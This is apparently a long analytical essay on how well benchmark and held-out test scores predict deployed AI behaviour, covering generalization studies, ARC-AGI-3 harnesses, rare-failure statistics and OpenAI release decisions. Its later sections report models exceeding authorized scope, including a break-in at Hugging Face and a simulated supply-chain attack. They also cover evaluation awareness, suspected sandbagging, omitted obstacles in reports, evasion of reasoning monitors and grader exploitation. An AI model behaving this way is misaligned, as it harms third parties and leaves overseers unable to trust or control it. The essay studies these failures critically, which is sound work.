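*Rethinking RL Evaluation* supports its argument with three stress tests. For the difficulty test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded MATH problems from 1 (easiest) to 5, and the researchers trained a separate model on each grade. The five 7B models had nearly the same average over all grades, between 78.6 and 80.1 percent. These averages did not show the larger difference on grade 5, where the model trained on that grade scored 64.0 percent and the other four scored between 52.0 and 57.0.

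These scores come from the training problems, so the grade 5 model had already been trained on the problems where it excelled. On a separate test set, it solved 52.5 percent of grade 5 problems, against 50.0 percent for both the grade 1 model and the starting model. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that each grade has 40 test problems and that this lead is a single problem. Training raised the grade 5 model's score by 12 points on the training problems and 2.5 points on the test problems. The comparison is rough with so few test problems, but it points to some memorization that the OPG did not detect.

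The 3B models give better evidence that training on hard problems helps. On grade 5 test problems, the starting model scored 22.5, the model trained on grade 1 problems scored 32.5, and the model trained on grade 5 problems scored 47.5. But the 10-point gain from training on easy problems contradicts the paper's claim that models trained this way fail to generalize to harder problems. The paper chose each model's checkpoint by its accuracy on this same test set, so the trained models' scores are probably somewhat too high.

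For the distance test, the researchers converted 44,785 problems into numerical vectors that represent their meaning. They trained on 2,000 problems from the middle of one cluster, divided the rest into five groups by distance from those 2,000, and sampled 80 test problems from each.

| Change from the starting model, in points | Closest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
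| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The benefit of training falls steadily with distance in both models, which makes the trend fairly credible. The evidence that training did harm in the farthest group is weaker, because scores fell by only about three problems out of 80 in one model and about two in the other. This test is close to the distant split needed to distinguish the explanations, but without an oracle trained on the farthest group, it does not show how much improvement was possible there.

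The third test changes a rule of mathematics and tells the model to use the new one. One problem redefines the number of divisors of an integer as the sum, rather than the product, of certain values. For 12, the new rule gives 5, but the model multiplied and answered 6. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.80 percent on ordinary problems to 41.20 percent on altered ones, and the 3B model's fell from 64.20 to 36.00 percent. Three doctoral students checked 50 altered problems and judged about 95 percent of them solvable, so faulty problems explain only a small part of the drop.

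The paper describes these failures as recitation instead of reasoning. But it doesn't report how the models did on the altered problems before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the training made recitation more common, less common or neither. The experiment shows only that a model can score well on MATH and still fail to follow an unfamiliar rule.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

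A 2023 study led by Robert Kirk found that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalized better to new inputs than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but produced less varied answers. Chu and colleagues titled their 2025 comparison of the two kinds of training "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes". In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues cite that paper as one of several in which reinforcement learning transferred more robustly. They also cite studies in which reinforcement learning interfered with existing skills or narrowed a model's behaviour. They note that most of this work used single-turn tasks, where the model answers once and receives no feedback from an environment.

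Their own study trained Qwen2.5 agents with GRPO in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. The agent shops online in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts *Minecraft* items in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and moves through a grid world in BabyAI. The table gives the 7B agents' scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts per task.

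| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No environment | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | **86.50** | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | **46.12** | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | **80.88** | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | **92.00** | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | **88.79** |

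Training raised an agent's score by an average of 41.5 points in its own environment (bold) but by only 3.4 points in the others. In absolute terms, the starting model averaged 37.4 over the five environments, while trained agents averaged 78.9 in their own environments and 40.8 in the others. Reporting only that transfer was "positive in most cases" would hide how far the agents were from competence in environments they had not trained in.

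A plain train-test gap would also be misleading, because it includes differences in difficulty between environments. The agent trained in BabyAI scored 88.79 there and averaged 26.76 elsewhere, a gap of 62 points. But the starting model already scored 37 points more in BabyAI than in the other environments, because BabyAI is easier. Training added only about 25 points to the gap, almost all from the agent's improvement in BabyAI.

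The averages also hide large differences between pairs of environments. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. Xi and colleagues attribute this to search skills that both tasks need. In their example, the agent pastes the whole instruction into the shop's search bar before training and searches for the key details afterward. Training on BabyAI instead lowered the WebShop score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the researchers think the agent came to depend on the list. This explanation doesn't fit their 3B results well, because the same training raised the smaller agent's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36.

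Agents generalized much better to new tasks in a familiar environment. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised a 7B agent's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.9 of an agent trained on both. Strong transfer across difficulty is one of Xi and colleagues' main findings, but *Rethinking RL Evaluation* did not find it. The studies differ in too many ways to say why, but learning how a website works may help with both easy and hard purchases, while hard mathematics problems can require ideas that easy ones do not.

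One way to cover more environments is to train on them in turn. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.88 of an agent trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell from 86.50 to 86.32. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. The resulting model is useful in more environments, but none of the five is left for a zero-shot test. When some environments were left out of training, transfer to them remained weak. The agent trained on TextCraft alone scored 38.30 in WebShop, and this fell to 23.0 after further training on BabyAI.

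### Unseen games in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests models on games designed to resemble neither existing video games nor one another. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gives no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. A game has several stages, which become harder and combine ideas from earlier ones. The benchmark calls these stages levels, but in the contextual framework the whole game is the context. The test can therefore still be zero-shot if a model learns from one stage to the next, just as it can if an agent remembers a dead end within an episode.

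The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. Let $h_l$ be the number of actions that a typical successful human tester needed for stage $l$, and $a_l$ the number that the model needed. A completed stage earns

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25 percent for the stage. The harness stops it at five times the human number, where a completed stage would earn only 4 percent. If the model completes the first $k$ of $n$ stages, its score for the game is

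$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

and the benchmark score is the average over games. Later stages count for more, and the first term prevents fast play on early stages from making up for unfinished ones. In a game with five stages, completing three at human speed earns $6/15$, or 40 percent, while completing all five with twice the human's actions earns 25 percent. The score is therefore not a completion rate.

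When the Foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The designers removed games that didn't meet this standard. An average person would score well below 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates 48 percent for the average tester on the public games.

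There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models through their providers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The designers made the private games different from the public ones so that practising on the public set would help less. Academic researchers mostly have to use the public set. *Schema* (2026), for instance, evaluates its method on all 25 public games, which have 183 stages, because the others are not generally available.

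Public scores are easy to inflate. The Foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human play. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a 100 percent public score from July 2026 for Tycho, a system whose language model can have a program built to simulate each game. ARC Prize does not normally verify the leaderboard's entries, and public scores do not measure how a system handles games its designers could not study.

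### One model in two harnesses

At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent on the semi-private games. In earlier tests on a variant of one public game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without a special harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers had built after studying a few public games. On another game, it scored 0.0 percent either way. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses contain human insight into particular games and are a poor way to measure a model's general ability.

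In July, OpenAI objected that the official harness also distorted the results. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each step. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarizes a long history. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Unlike the harnesses that the Foundation had criticized, these settings contain no hints about the games.

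ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This is true only if the common interface suits every model equally well. When the harness deletes a model's earlier reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning loses more performance than one trained to write everything down.

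When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize published results for two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games, by how much reasoning the model was set to do:

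| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Both columns use the same model and games, so the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 is neither a train-test gap nor progress over time. At low reasoning effort, the harness changes the score by 80 points. The model scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The small differences within the adapter column may be due to chance, since ARC Prize reports a single run rather than an average.

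The Standard result allows models to be compared under one interface, while the adapter result measures the model together with the memory system its developer built for it. Cobbe and colleagues similarly gave their maze agents a network with memory, which doesn't invalidate those agents' scores. But models must be tested with the same kind of harness to be compared fairly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, so the like-for-like improvement was about 55 points rather than 92.

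Even for that improvement, it is unclear how much came from reinforcement learning or from training on similar games. OpenAI's training data are not public, so outsiders have no training return with which to calculate a train-test gap. ARC Prize instead compares scores on the public and semi-private games, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private games have leaked. In Procgen, a narrow gap would usually be taken as a sign of good generalization, but here it could reflect either better generalization or contamination.

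Uncertainty about the sets' relative difficulty complicates this check. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set, with lower scores expected. Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the official test, which fits the earlier description. Until the difference in difficulty is clear, a gap of a few points in either direction is hard to interpret.

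Later results leave even less room for the comparison. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with a provider adapter. Tufa Labs won the separate competition, which uses the fully private games, with 72.56 percent. That score is not directly comparable with Astra's 62.7 percent, because entrants could build their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize describes Tufa Labs' mid-year entry, an example of such a specialized system, as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running code.

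## From a test score to a deployment decision

Someone deciding whether to release an agent needs to know how often it will fail at its users' tasks and how much harm those failures will do. A held-out score provides this information only if the test tasks resemble the users' tasks. Users may bring the same kinds of task in different proportions, as well as kinds the test didn't include.

### Reweighting to the users' tasks

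Suppose a company has tested two coding agents, A and B, on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The company knows roughly what its own programmers will ask for and what a failure costs. All figures here are invented.

| Task | Share of benchmark | Share of users' tasks | A's success rate | B's success rate | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bug fix | 70% | 30% | 95% | 85% | $10 |
| New feature | 20% | 40% | 75% | 80% | $50 |
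| Database migration | 10% | 30% | 40% | 65% | $400 |

If $w_k$ is the share of tasks in category $k$, $s_k$ the success rate and $c_k$ the cost of a failure, then

$$\text{average success} = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad \text{failure cost per task} = \sum_k w_k (1 - s_k)\, c_k.$$

With the benchmark's shares, A averages 85.5 percent and B 82.0. With the users' shares, A averages 70.5 percent and B 77.0, so the ranking reverses. Failures would cost the company an average of $77.15 per task with A and $46.45 with B, almost all of it from migrations.

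Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it gives more weight to categories with few test tasks, such as migrations, of which the benchmark has only 50. For A, the standard error of the average rises from about 1.4 percentage points with the benchmark's shares to about 2.7 with the users' shares. The calculation also assumes that the users' migrations are about as hard as the benchmark's.

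Reweighting can't account for a category that the benchmark lacks. If a tenth of users' tasks were of a kind nobody had tested, and A succeeded on 70.5 percent of the rest, its overall success rate could be anywhere from about 63 to 73 percent.

### What a clean test leaves open

An average over a few hundred tasks says little about failures that happen once in thousands of uses. Suppose each use fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

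$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 percent, or 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. Lowering the bound to 10 failures in 10 million uses would take 3 million trials without a failure.

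A small train-test gap doesn't rule out rare failures. An agent with no failures in 10,000 training episodes and none in 10,000 test episodes has a gap of zero, but so, on average, does an agent that fails three times in every 10,000 episodes on both sets. A small gap may give some assurance about average performance after deployment, but not about failures too rare to appear in either average.

Even the $3/n$ bound is often too optimistic. A tester who runs 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 trials but only 100 draws from the users' tasks, so up to about 3 percent of users' prompts could still cause a failure every time. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles. The bound also does not cover people who search for prompts that make the model fail.

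### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Running a prompt once and recording a pass treats a prompt that never causes harm the same as one that causes it once in a thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If $n$ prompts have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one unwanted answer is

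$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

With a million prompts at one in a million each, this is about 63 percent, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

A larger deployment will also include more extreme prompts than the test did. To estimate how extreme, the researchers convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow

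$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten scores and extend the line. A test of 1,000 prompts shows how quickly the scores rise from the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent. The line then predicts the score of the top 0.001 percent, which a deployment with 100,000 prompts would be expected to reach.

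Most of the experiments used prompts that asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. To save computation, the researchers usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword rather than the probability of any useful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

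Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72 percent of the tail method's forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had a larger average error, 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail method.

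A forecast within a factor of ten can help spot a problem but may be too rough for deciding on a release, since 300 failures and 3,000 could lead to different decisions. Going from 10,000 trials to 10 million uses is a thousandfold increase, the largest Jones and colleagues tested. They drew test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, so the accuracy figures do not cover users who find new uses for a model or attackers who adapt to its refusals.

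### Passing tests and doing useful work

A benchmark can contain the right tasks and still overstate usefulness if its grader accepts work that users would reject. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares automated tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests in 38 percent of its attempts (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and found that none could be added to the project's code without substantial further work.

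Four of the 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. In one, the main function was wrong even though the attempt passed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original programmers took per task. The average estimate for all 15 attempts was 42 minutes.

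Four attempts are too few to show that passing code is never mergeable. Applying the exact form of the bound above to successes instead of failures gives $1 - 0.05^{1/4}$, so the true share of passing code that is mergeable could be as high as 53 percent.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes.

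Because reviewers disagree even about good code, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted scores 50. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average about 24 points lower than the automatic test score (standard error 2.7), compared with about 35 points lower without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some only broke the project's style rules, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

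A company can't estimate a merge rate by subtracting 24 points from a benchmark score, because the difference was about 18 points in one project and 23 in another, and it may change with newer models. The models also had only one attempt, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems.

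### Tests built from real use

The most direct way to match users' mix of tasks is to sample from it. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or running a small beta test, though both can become outdated as usage changes. For a chatbot, a developer can give the new model a random sample of old prompts. Testing an agent this way is harder because once it acts differently from the old model, the environment's recorded responses no longer apply. The developer then needs a simulator to respond to the new actions.

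OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. This traffic contains real work, but OpenAI's employees may ask for different things than its customers do.

For GDPval v2, OpenAI drew tasks from projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 6.2 points higher on this benchmark than GPT-6 Astra. A customer can use that difference to help choose between the models, but not to estimate how many assignments either would complete.

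The same article describes two tests whose scoring is closer to a deployer's needs. On questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5 percent of questions. Its average success rate per attempt could be from 62.5 to 92.5 percent, depending on how it did on the other questions, but someone who needs dependable answers will care more about how often all five attempts were right. In a test of legal work, any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero, so the score reflects part of the harm a failure would cause.

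Developers can also base a test on a known accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, informed by that incident, that measures how often a model exceeds its authorized scope when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. If the test had 300 trials, a result of 0 percent would still be compatible with a true rate of 1 percent.

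Simulated cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized attack on the suppliers of a target's software in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in those tests. The two sets of results are compatible because the tests put the models in different situations, but a customer who saw only one set would misjudge how reliably the newer model stays within its limits. Developers who design a test around a known failure and then work to prevent that failure can expect a better score on that test than on related ones.

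### Memory and feedback after release

A zero-shot test measures how an agent performs the first time it encounters a task, but many deployed systems keep notes between sessions and receive corrections from users. By a customer's tenth request, the agent has data from its deployment environment. Kirk and colleagues exclude such data from their definition of zero-shot generalization, partly because current deep reinforcement learning agents often learn too slowly or too unsafely to be trained during deployment. They list fast adaptation after deployment and continual learning as areas that need more research.

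A first-attempt score can underestimate how much of an agent's work will be accepted if the agent gets to revise it after feedback. If reviewers accept half of its changes at once and half of the rest after a round of comments, the final acceptance rate is 75 percent.

Memory can also preserve mistakes. An agent that wrongly notes that a customer's database has daily backups may take risks with it in every later session. Failures then come in clusters, and the $3/n$ bound no longer applies to individual tasks. If a bad note can spoil all the work for one customer, 10,000 tasks without a failure from 100 customers are closer to 100 independent trials than to 10,000. To measure these effects, a developer can run long sequences of tasks with memory on and report success on the first, tenth and hundredth task separately.

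### When a model recognizes a test

Even tasks copied from real use become unrepresentative if the model can tell that it is being tested and acts differently as a result. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of tests and never fails in those, but fails 1 percent of the time when it takes a task to be real. Its measured failure rate is

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001.$$

The developer would expect 10,000 failures in 10 million uses and get 100,000. More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. If the model recognized training and test environments equally often, the train-test gap could not reveal the problem either.

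OpenAI's tests found more signs of such evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model may recognize a test without changing its behaviour. Researchers can check for a change by giving the model the same task with more and fewer clues that it is a test, then comparing the results.

The bias can go in either direction. The AI Security Institute noted that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of the simulation may have influenced its behaviour, and the model sometimes justified an action outside its scope by calling it harmless. A model that attacks a target because it believes the target is simulated might behave better with a real one.

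A model may also do worse on purpose when a good score could lead to restrictions. thezvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra did this on tests of biological knowledge, where its scores fell slightly in OpenAI's own testing while one outside group found large improvements. But the groups used different tests, which alone could explain the disagreement.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what it had done. That bar is an absolute standard, but Jain also reportedly said that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations (Free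 Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). This second finding compares two models on the same tests and is not a train-test gap, which neither account mentions.

The two explanations are compatible, since if the predecessor barely met the bar, a slightly worse model would miss it. But an overall comparison with the predecessor might have favoured release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the new model was less likely than before to slack off when a task got difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. If each kind of behaviour has its own minimum standard, greater persistence cannot make up for a failure to stay within scope.

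OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November also suggests that doing worse than a predecessor on some measures was not enough to block deployment. Its system card, as thezvi quotes it, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released it with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet.

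Leaving out obstacles resembles the reporting problem that Jain cited against GPT-6.1 Astra. The problem may have been milder this time and the model may have met the threshold, or OpenAI may have relied on the added safeguards. Without the threshold and both models' scores, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a fixed standard or made an overall judgement.

### How much weight benchmarks should carry

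One argument for giving held-out tests a large role is that they reveal problems before users encounter them, as OpenAI's internal tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Running the same tasks on successive models also shows declines that staff might miss in everyday use. Outsiders can repeat a published test, but they can't check a company's general impression that its model is ready, which may also be more vulnerable to commercial pressure.

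Critics point out that it is easy to read too much into a good score, especially once developers train models to do well on similar tasks. METR warned in 2025 that improving scores on automatically graded tasks might encourage models to exploit the grader without making programmers more productive. In a 2026 study, it advised people who forecast AI's effects to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence, not as decisive. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores from a more capable model would mean that safety is falling behind. He considers OpenAI's tests of whether a model can speed up AI research good enough only when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

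The critics' case is strongest for rare and severe failures. A few hundred well-chosen tasks can estimate the success rate on ordinary work to within a few percentage points, and a company could reasonably base most of its decision on that estimate if failures do little harm and are easy to notice. But no test of that size can show that a disaster happens less than once in a million uses, so a clean result should count for little in judging that risk. Even one severe failure in a realistic test, however, shows that the model can fail in that way, and it can justify a delay without a precise estimate of the rate. If a model passes, a limited release with close monitoring adds evidence from real tasks while few people are exposed.
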